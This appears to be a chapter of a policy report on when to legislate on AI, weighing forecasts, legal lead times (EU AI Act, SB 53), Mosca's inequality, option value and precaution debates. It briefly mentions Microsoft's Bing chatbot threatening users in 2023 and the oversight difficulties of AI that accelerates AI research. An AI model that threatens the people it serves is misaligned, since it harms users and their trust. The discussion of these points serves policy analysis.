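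### What economists expect if AI advances fast

Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, asked people to forecast AI progress separately from its effects. They included 69 economists and 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy. Each person forecast the American economy first with no assumption about AI, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table gives the median answers with no assumption and under rapid progress.

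| | Economists, no assumption | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, no assumption | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58.3% | 55% | 60% | 54% |

Even if machines can do most human work by 2030, the typical economist expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. Economists most often cite slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. An extra percentage point of growth still makes a large difference over time, since an economy growing at 3.5% doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

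If AI progresses slowly, economists expect 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, which is 4.2 points more than under rapid progress. In a population of about 270 million adults, that gap is roughly 11 million people. The researchers round this to 10 million and warn that the slow and rapid scenarios might also differ in ways other than AI progress. The economists' opinions varied very widely. Their combined answers give about a one in seven chance that, under rapid progress, fewer than 45% of adults will be in the workforce by 2050.

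Economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would therefore probably leave them disagreeing about jobs almost as much as before. A legislator deciding about unemployment insurance may learn more from an expert on AI's economic effects than from another witness on timelines.

These forecasts are limited evidence of expert opinion. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, which took about eight hours and closed in February 2026. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and they might well give it more after METR's findings about Anthropic. In the "slow" scenario, by 2030 AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and agents are already close to that. The forecasts that assume rapid progress should be less outdated, because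 they never depended on how likely it was.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a general theory of why AI adoption is slow. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, their development into useful products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which happens at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions and regulators keep adoption decades behind what the technology can do in the areas where mistakes do the most harm.

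Driverless cars and radiology both fit this pattern of slow adoption well. Programming fits it less well, because a large share of programmers changed how they work within about two years. They could change quickly because they can test code before anyone relies on it and don't need a license to work.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But gradual effects at the start do not make AI a normal technology, according to *AI is not normal technology*, and slowing down defenders is especially dangerous while attackers speed up.

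The theory works best when an effect grows with the number of users. Two of the effects that worry people most don't grow this way, and one of them is AI that speeds up AI research. The people who use the tool also built it and work in the same building, no regulator has to approve it, and a mistake usually wastes computing time rather than killing someone. METR estimates that one company, Anthropic, is improving its models about twice as fast. Such a speedup would matter just as much if no hospital or bank had bought any AI.

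The other is cyberattack. The furniture company needed a system that was right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can use one that rarely works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. Criminals also don't worry about liability or wait for approval. The people defending a hospital's computers have to do both, and they must test every repair before installing it, so their slow adoption can make the danger worse.

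Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is a sensible response to cyberattacks whether or not they are right about AI, but it is less obviously suited to AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, because outsiders may not know what they need to withstand.

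Even if they are right about the pace, their theory does not justify postponing every law. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. A legislature can therefore expect slow change in employment and fast change in computer security, and time each law by the date that matters for it.

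| Kind of law | Date it depends on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud | First easy public access | Past |
| Testing and security rules for the most capable models | The first model that can do serious damage, even if only its developer has it | Past for some computer break-ins |
| Oversight of AI that does AI research | The day a laboratory's own staff come to rely on it | Probably past at Anthropic, though full automation is still to come |
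| Safety and liability rules for driverless taxis | First commercial service in the area | Past in 14 American cities, still to come in Washington, D.C. |
| Rules on AI that diagnoses without a doctor | First hospitals ready to use it that way | Radiologists still make the diagnosis in ordinary practice |
| Retraining and unemployment insurance | Wide use in the occupations affected | Early, with mixed evidence of lost jobs |
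| Replacing taxes on wages | A lasting fall in the share of adults who work | Economists expect a gradual fall by 2050, and a larger one if AI advances fast |

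## Comparing the time a law takes with the time left

Once legislators know which date matters for a law, they have to forecast how quickly they can act, as well as how quickly the technology will develop, to judge whether the law could be working by then. A law's lead time, which runs from the start of work on it to the day it has effect in practice, is often several times longer than the debate reported in the news.

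### The stages of lead time

Officials first have to draft the law, which includes finding out what the problem is and consulting the people it affects. The legislature then has to pass it. Regulators or standards bodies then write detailed rules, because an engineer who reads that a system needs adequate testing still doesn't know which tests to run. Companies need time to comply. Opponents may also sue, and a court can suspend a law while it hears the case. In September 2022 California's governor signed a law on websites that children use, due to take effect in July 2024. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023, an appeals court lifted part of the block, and the judge blocked it again in March 2025.

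The best starting point for an estimate is how long the same legislature took over similar laws. An analyst can then adjust that figure for the particular bill, for example if it depends on technical standards that nobody has written. Adding up the time for each stage can overestimate the total, since companies may start preparing before the rules are final. It can also underestimate the total because it leaves out delays, which can be considerable.

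### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a discussion paper on regulating AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, banning a few uses and setting requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

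The technology changed during those three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and a model with so many uses fits badly into a scheme based on particular ones. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Parliament and the Council of national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable. The chapter's duties began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

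If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT's release before proposing a law, and the law had then taken just as long, those duties would have started in early 2027. A narrower law might have moved faster, but having a bill under negotiation saved time, even though its drafters had not planned for the product that later worried people most.

The Act's duties start in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed several of the dates. The table combines the Parliament's guide with the law firm Cooley's comparison of old and new deadlines.

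| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties, with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
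| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as planned, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The high-risk rules were delayed because the work that follows a law's passage fell behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The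 European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, gives both delays as reasons.

The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Until it took effect, a careful company had to prepare for a deadline that it expected the EU to postpone.

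The multiplier used to assess technology forecasts can also be applied to this timetable. In 2024 the EU expected the main high-risk rules to apply 24 months after the Act entered into force. They will now take 40 months, if the new date holds, which is 60% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project calculated a pace of about 65% for *AI 2027*, a scenario that critics called wildly optimistic. The two forecasts were off by similar amounts, so legislators who distrust AI forecasts have about as much reason to distrust forecasts of their own laws.

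Extra time does not by itself improve a law. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. Someone who thinks the requirements are right could equally object that job applicants must wait 16 more months for protection.

The same regulation shows that the EU can also move quickly. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the regulation. Regulators can enforce a ban like this without waiting for technical standards, although companies still have to work out which safeguards are good enough.

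### California's SB 53

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took much less time. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced. But the work began earlier, with SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Measured from that bill's introduction, the process took almost two years, whereas the EU's main high-risk rules will have taken nearly eight years from the Commission's discussion paper.

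The two laws require very different things. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A company can publish a plan without waiting for a committee to define a good one. The EU's high-risk rules apply to many kinds of product in 27 countries and require companies to show that each system meets set requirements. SB 53 took less time partly because it requires less, so its two years would be a poor estimate of how long a law requiring government testing would take.

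### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a simple rule for comparing lead time with the time left. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised it for the danger that quantum computers will break the codes that protect the internet. These machines use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Mosca's inequality has three quantities:

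- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years it will take to switch to a safer code.
- *z* is the number of years until somebody can break the present code.

If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, it is already too late to protect everything, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and wait until they can be decrypted. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a summary of American policy, calls this by its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later".

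Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for ten years (*x*), switching codes will take seven years (*y*), and someone will be able to break the old code in 15 years (*z*). Then *x* + *y* is 17, two more than *z*. A cable the ministry sends in the old code in year six should stay secret until year 16, but a spy who kept a copy can read it in year 15. All the cables sent in the old code during the last two years of the switch have this problem. To protect them, the ministry should have started switching two years ago, when the danger was 17 years away.

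For many laws *x* is zero, so the law is late only if its lead time is longer than the time left. A law against AI-assisted fraud, for example, can start protecting people on the day it takes effect. Other laws have an equivalent of *x*, because people make long-lasting choices before the law applies. Suppose hospitals keep a scanner for 12 years, and a law requiring scanners to accept security updates takes three years to apply. Some hospitals will buy unprotected scanners just before then and still be using them 15 years from now. The law is late if AI that can break into those scanners arrives sooner than that.

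The inequality still needs a forecast of *z*, which is as uncertain as any AI timeline, but an organisation can find out *x* and *y* for itself. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key code by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. (Public-key codes let two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and let a sender sign a message.) With *x* and *y* both at several years, these probabilities for *z* were a reason to start at once, though a committee that heard only "probably not before 2031" might have relaxed.

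### Replacing codes before anyone had broken them

The American government started preparing for quantum computers early. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to propose codes that would resist them. It received 82 proposals, and cryptographers spent years trying to break them. The testing was worth the time, because in 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a promising candidate, in about an hour. NIST published its first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024, before any quantum computer could break the codes in use.

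Finished standards protect nobody until organisations adopt them. The federal government originally aimed to complete the switch by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2026) that brought the date forward for agencies' most important systems outside national security. Those systems must use the new standards to agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Mosca's inequality suggests why the deadline for keys comes first. Stored messages are at risk from the day someone copies them, but a forger generally has to break the code before faking a signature, so *x* is close to zero for most signatures.

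The order's drafters gave one reason for it, the prospect of adversaries having large quantum computers. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an introduction by the National Security Agency, also presents the new codes as protection against quantum computers.

A different threat appeared on 2 December 2026, when American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some codes now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics of the codes and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

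Official plans had stressed quantum hardware, but the threat came from AI that is good at mathematics. Cryptographers knew that someone might find a better method of attack using ordinary computers. SIKE was broken that way, and Trump's order defines post-quantum codes as resistant to both quantum and ordinary computers. The deadlines, however, were based on forecasts about quantum computers. An agency that believed those computers were 20 years away could have called the whole effort premature, and its forecast might still prove correct.

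The early start helped because the same remedy works against both threats. If NIST had begun only after the announcement in December 2026 and taken as long as it actually did, its standards would have been ready in the second half of 2034. It would probably have worked faster in an emergency, but people would have had less time to discover that a candidate was flawed, as SIKE was.

Much of the switch still lies ahead. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, all new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that agencies may never be able to secure some equipment on sale today. Such equipment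 keeps using the old encryption until its owner replaces it, which lengthens *y*. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026), an executive at QuSecure, which sells post-quantum security, sees a "significant" gap between most organisations and the 2030 deadline. QuSecure gains from such warnings, but the federal government gave itself until 2035, which also suggests that the switch is difficult.

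Early action did not produce a perfect answer either. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for two of the three new standards. Otto reports that the method does not break them in practice, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST had allowed for this possibility. The third standard, a slower signature method, relies on different mathematics, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup for agreeing on keys, though some organisations may still have to switch standards twice.

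This is a single, favourable case. Governments have also prepared for dangers that never came, and a remedy for one threat will not always work against another. Still, the case shows that legislators can judge an early start by more than whether the original forecast came true.

### What two years of study can cost

Mosca's inequality uses a single number for *z*, but a legislature usually has probabilities for a range of dates. Suppose Congress begins a law on testing advanced AI in December 2026. It takes a year to draft and pass the law, an agency takes another year to write the rules, and companies get six months to comply. The law takes effect after 2.5 years, in mid-2029. If Congress first studies the subject for two years, the law takes effect in mid-2031. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive by mid-2029 and a 55% chance that it will arrive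 by mid-2031.

| When the capability arrives | Chance | Law started now | Law started after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2029 | 30% | Late | Late |
| Between mid-2029 and mid-2031 | 25% | In time | Late |
| After mid-2031, or never | 45% | In time | In time |

Waiting changes the outcome only in the middle row, where a delayed law is late but one started immediately would have been in time. The chance of this is 25% (55% − 30%). The 55% chance that a delayed law will be late overstates the effect of waiting, because in more than half of those cases a law started immediately would have been late too.

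Another forecaster expects slower progress and gives 5% by mid-2029 and 12% by mid-2031. Waiting then adds only 7 percentage points to the chance that the law comes too late, and two years of study look much more reasonable. Waiting can also add less risk under a faster forecast. With 75% by the first date and 90% by the second, it adds 15 points, less than in the original example, because even a law started today would probably be late. A legislator who believes that forecast needs a kind of law that takes less time, perhaps one closer to SB 53.

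Delays after work on a law begins can do much of the harm of a late start. Suppose the original forecaster spreads the middle 25% evenly over the two years, or 12.5 percentage points a year. If work on the law starts now but the timetable slips by 16 months, as it did for the EU's main high-risk rules, the chance that the law is late rises from 30% to about 47%. That increase is two-thirds of what two years of study would cause, without the knowledge gained from studying.

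Study may also speed up the later stages. If it saved six months of drafting and rule-making, the delayed law would take effect after four years, and waiting would add about 19% instead of 25%. A legislature can often avoid much of this increase by studying and drafting at the same time. Wiener introduced SB 53 while a group of experts that Newsom had appointed after the earlier veto was still working. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote the bill in July to include its ideas.

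## Weighing a law that comes too early against one that comes too late

In the testing-law example, two years of study added 25 percentage points to the chance that the law would come too late. Whether that makes the delay a mistake depends on how much harm a late law would fail to prevent, how much harm a needless law would do, and what the legislature could learn in two years.

### What waiting is worth

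In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher worked out when it is better to wait before developing wilderness that nobody could restore afterward. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government can dam a valley, and the dam would be worth $100 million. The untouched valley is worth either $40 million or $140 million, with equal chances, and a survey due in a year will show which. The valley's average value is $90 million, so a government that had to decide today would build the dam. If it waits for the survey, the dam will be worth only $95 million because it starts late, but the government can build if the valley is worth $40 million and keep the valley if it is worth $140 million. Waiting therefore yields either $95 million or $140 million, an average of $117.5 million, which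 is $17.5 million more than building today.

The information is worth $22.5 million, and the delay costs $5 million of that. Economists call this value "quasi-option value". In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that could build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building, so it should sometimes wait even if the factory looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their idea relates to the earlier idea of quasi-option value.

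According to the OECD, quasi-option value exists only when there is uncertainty, the choice is hard to undo and there is a chance to learn more. If engineers could remove the dam at no cost, the government might as well build it today. If the survey never came, waiting would waste $5 million.

The case for waiting to regulate AI depends on lawmakers learning more in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. Some evidence about AI does, because anyone can test a public model. But companies hold much of the rest, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings showed. A legislature that waits without requiring companies to disclose anything may learn little.

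### Irreversible laws and irreversible harms

People who want to wait see the law itself as hard to reverse. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and firms that have already paid may lobby to keep a rule that holds back new competitors. Bad rules can last for decades. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and Parliament did not free light cars from the rule until 1896.

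Releasing a technology can also be irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. Quasi-option value is then a reason to restrict the technology until people know more about it. Legislators therefore have to ask which mistake would be harder to reverse. A legislature can usually amend a law, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, although companies that had prepared for the old deadline could not recover the money they had spent.

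In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether the new one has disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage.

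Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one worked example, the chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

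If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because faster improvement makes a disaster worse and a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing. But this figure depends heavily on the model's discount rate, which reduces the value of future gains and losses by 4% a year. Growth of 3.8% nearly cancels the discount, so lasting damage counts about seven times as much as it does with growth of 2.6%. The model cannot handle growth above 4%.

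Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge other limits. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology, but early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would favour small experiments. They got their starting risk of 20% by doubling the 10% chance of an existential catastrophe that they took from an AI Impacts survey.

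The model is therefore a poor guide to dates. It is more useful for showing that companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to hold back only the most dangerous uses until the risk looks lower. This reasoning applies to harm that grows with adoption, not to a single system that does damage inside a laboratory.

### A rule for comparing the two mistakes

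A legislature deciding whether to wait can make a rough comparison with five numbers:

- *s* is the chance that evidence gathered while waiting will show that the law is needless.
- *C* is the cost of the law, including useful products that it delays or prevents.
- *q* is the added chance of being late because of the wait.
- *e* is the share of the loss that the law would avert if it came in time.
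- *L* is the average loss if the capability arrives and there is no law, counting the cases in which nothing goes wrong.

Waiting saves *s* × *C* and loses *q* × *e* × *L*. In the table, the law costs 1 unit, which could be $1 billion, it would avert half of the loss, and there is an even chance that evidence will show it to be needless.

| Case | *q* | *L* | Waiting saves | Waiting loses | Better choice |
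|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Act now |
| The legislature distrusts the forecasters | 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| The harm is smaller | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Wait |

In the second case, a legislator has no reason to prefer waiting, even if they think the forecasters have exaggerated the risk of delay fivefold. In the third case, waiting is better even if the legislator fully trusts the forecast. With *q* at 0.25, the break-even loss is four times the cost of the law.

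The rule leaves out the possibility that waiting may produce a better law. Suppose two years of study would raise the share of the loss averted from 50% to 60%, and there is a 20% chance that the capability will arrive after the delayed law takes effect. The improvement is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.4, which raises the gain from waiting to 0.9. That is still less than 2.5, but the improvement could decide a closer case. The rule also leaves out that a legislature that acts now can repeal a needless law and save part of its cost, so waiting saves less than *s* × *C*.

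A law can also do harm, which would make *e* negative. For example, it might convince the public that a weak safety test is strong. The rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, although a country might never recover from the larger loss.

### Testing the claim "wrong before, so wait"

The argument from failed predictions sounds like a single step, but it needs five claims to be true.

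1. **Past forecasts about AI failed.** Many did, and some well-known promoters of short timelines have been years too early. But since 2022, people in surveys and tournaments have mostly expected too little from AI software.
2. **Present forecasts are therefore unreliable.** This is fair for exact dates, since only a third to a half of technology forecasts come true roughly on time. It is less fair for a forecast that extends a well-measured trend by one year.
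3. **If the forecasts are unreliable, the capability is far off.** This does not follow. Suppose a committee's best guess is 2035, and it gives a two-thirds chance to the years from 2033 to 2037. On a bell curve, the chance of arrival before 2029 is about 0.1%. If the committee then learns that such forecasts are three times less accurate than it thought, it should widen the range to 2029 to 2041. The chance of arrival before 2029 rises to 16%.
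4. **If the capability is probably far off, waiting is cheap.** An added risk of only 5% was enough for a tie in the table, because the loss was 20 times the cost of the law.
5. **Evidence will arrive in time to act on it.** This depends on whether anyone is collecting the evidence, and on whether the legislature can finish a law between the warning and the harm.

A narrower version of the argument holds. If a particular forecaster has repeatedly given dates that were too early for the same kind of event, a legislator should use a lower probability of early arrival than that forecaster gives. That may reduce *q* enough to make waiting the better choice, but the legislator still has to estimate the other four numbers.

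### Precaution and its critics

The opposite argument often relies on the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle has no universally accepted definition, according to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2015), and stronger versions would require developers to prove that a product is safe.

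The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids regulating. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, especially when a vivid disaster comes easily to mind.

Nitrites in meat illustrate Sunstein's problem. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning these preservatives because they can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that regulators still allowed nitrites but made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. An AI rule that kept a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals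 could involve the same kind of trade-off. Sunstein's criticism does not support waiting in every case, though, because he accepts a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes.

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, makes a stronger case for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that governments should allow new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it will do serious harm. In his view, courts, competition and changing habits can deal with most problems as they appear. He adds that policies written around the worst case also prevent benefits, which go uncounted because the products that would have provided them are never built. His main example is the internet, which grew quickly in the United States under light rules.

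That is a good reason to give *C* a high value. Thierer's approach works best when a harm is small at first, people can trace it to a company, and the company can pay for it. A court can compensate someone for a faulty product, but it cannot remove a stolen model from thousands of computers or collect full damages from an insolvent company.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to another reason for waiting, the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that the available evidence makes AI look safer than it is. Companies decide what to publish, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely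 nine times before it exploded during launch.

The three researchers also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

They argue that limited knowledge is a reason to pass rules that produce knowledge, such as a duty to register powerful models or report accidents, even if it may be a good reason to postpone rules about what companies can do with AI. The researchers list 15 such knowledge-producing measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. If a reporting law costs a tenth as much as the law in the table and averts a fifth as much of the loss, the break-even loss falls from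 4 to 2, even before counting the value of the reports.

Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the downside of registering models "practically negligible". Registration takes staff time, and a government database of powerful models could leak. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because researchers had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, and there is no comparable body of data on AI catastrophes. A sceptic who argues like a tobacco lobbyist could still be right.

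Some of the people they criticise hold views fairly close to their own. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose article is one of their main targets, want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". But they also call for a registry and incident reporting, without saying what role regulators should play. The two sides disagree more sharply about bans, licences and other rules that are hard to reverse.

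The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. This makes the disagreement hard to settle. When evidence arrives slowly, two years of waiting are less likely to settle whether the law is needed, which lowers *s* in the rule, and fast progress can raise *q*. Both changes favour acting sooner. But weak evidence also makes it harder to know what the law should require, which lowers *e* and favours waiting.

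The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It describes plausible futures up to 2030 in which progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

### When the imagined loss is enormous

Under any rule that multiplies a probability by a loss, a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. Suppose a campaigner says that AI could cause a loss a million times the cost of a law. Even if *q* × *e* is only one in a million, the expected loss from waiting equals the law's cost, while waiting saves at most half that cost. The campaigner therefore wins with a probability that nobody can check. An opponent can do the same by imagining that the law would prevent a cure for cancer, which makes *C*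 enormous.

A legislature can avoid much of this by starting with the break-even loss. If the law in the table costs $1 billion, legislators can ask whether the average loss without it would exceed $4 billion. They can consider that using evidence such as the cost of past cyberattacks. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage. If ordinary losses are enough to justify the law, legislators don't have to agree on the odds of human extinction.

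If the case for a law depends on an extreme loss, its supporters should have to explain how the loss would happen, what finding would make them lower the probability, and how this particular law would help. The last is often the hardest to explain. A law that makes companies publish safety plans might prevent some accidents, but it would do little to stop a hostile government from building a dangerous system, so *e* is close to zero for that danger.

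This does not remove the problem completely, because nobody can run a trial of a disaster that would kill millions of people. Legislators would still have to judge whether the explanation is plausible, but they would be judging something experts can criticise, not just the size of a number.

### Late action and false alarms

History offers some evidence about whether governments more often regulate too early or too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001, examines hazards that governments were slow to control. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral once common in buildings, is one of the clearest cases.

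Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, in 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths, and by 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study published in 1930 found lung disease in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998.

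Waiting for evidence worked badly because the cancer takes about 40 years to appear. Whenever researchers showed that past conditions had been deadly, companies could say that factories had since become less dusty, and it would take decades to find out whether the newer conditions were deadly too. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 expected Dutch victims. That makes *e* about 0.65, though the estimate was made for a campaign group.

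Asbestos also prevented fires and saved energy, and good substitutes for most uses became available only by the 1970s. The case is an imperfect guide to AI forecasts because Deane was reporting injuries that had already happened, while many warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet. It is better evidence for following up the first reports of harm than for acting on a prediction alone.

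The European Environment Agency's cases cannot show how often early warnings are right, because it chose hazards that had turned out to be real. All 14 cases in the first volume involved such hazards, and many of their authors had worked on the hazards. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none they considered suitable. In a later chapter, the agency says only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe precautionary action.

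Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the second volume. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and counted one as false only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
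| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner's numbers do not justify the confidence of their conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced". If every uncertain case turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 41%. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes costly rules against real but tiny risks, the kind of rule many critics of regulation complain about.

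Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating officials' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The 88 cases also cannot show how often precautionary laws are needless, because they are complaints that critics chose to publish, not a random sample of regulations.

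Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977, after studies found tumours in rats, and did not lift the requirement until 2000.

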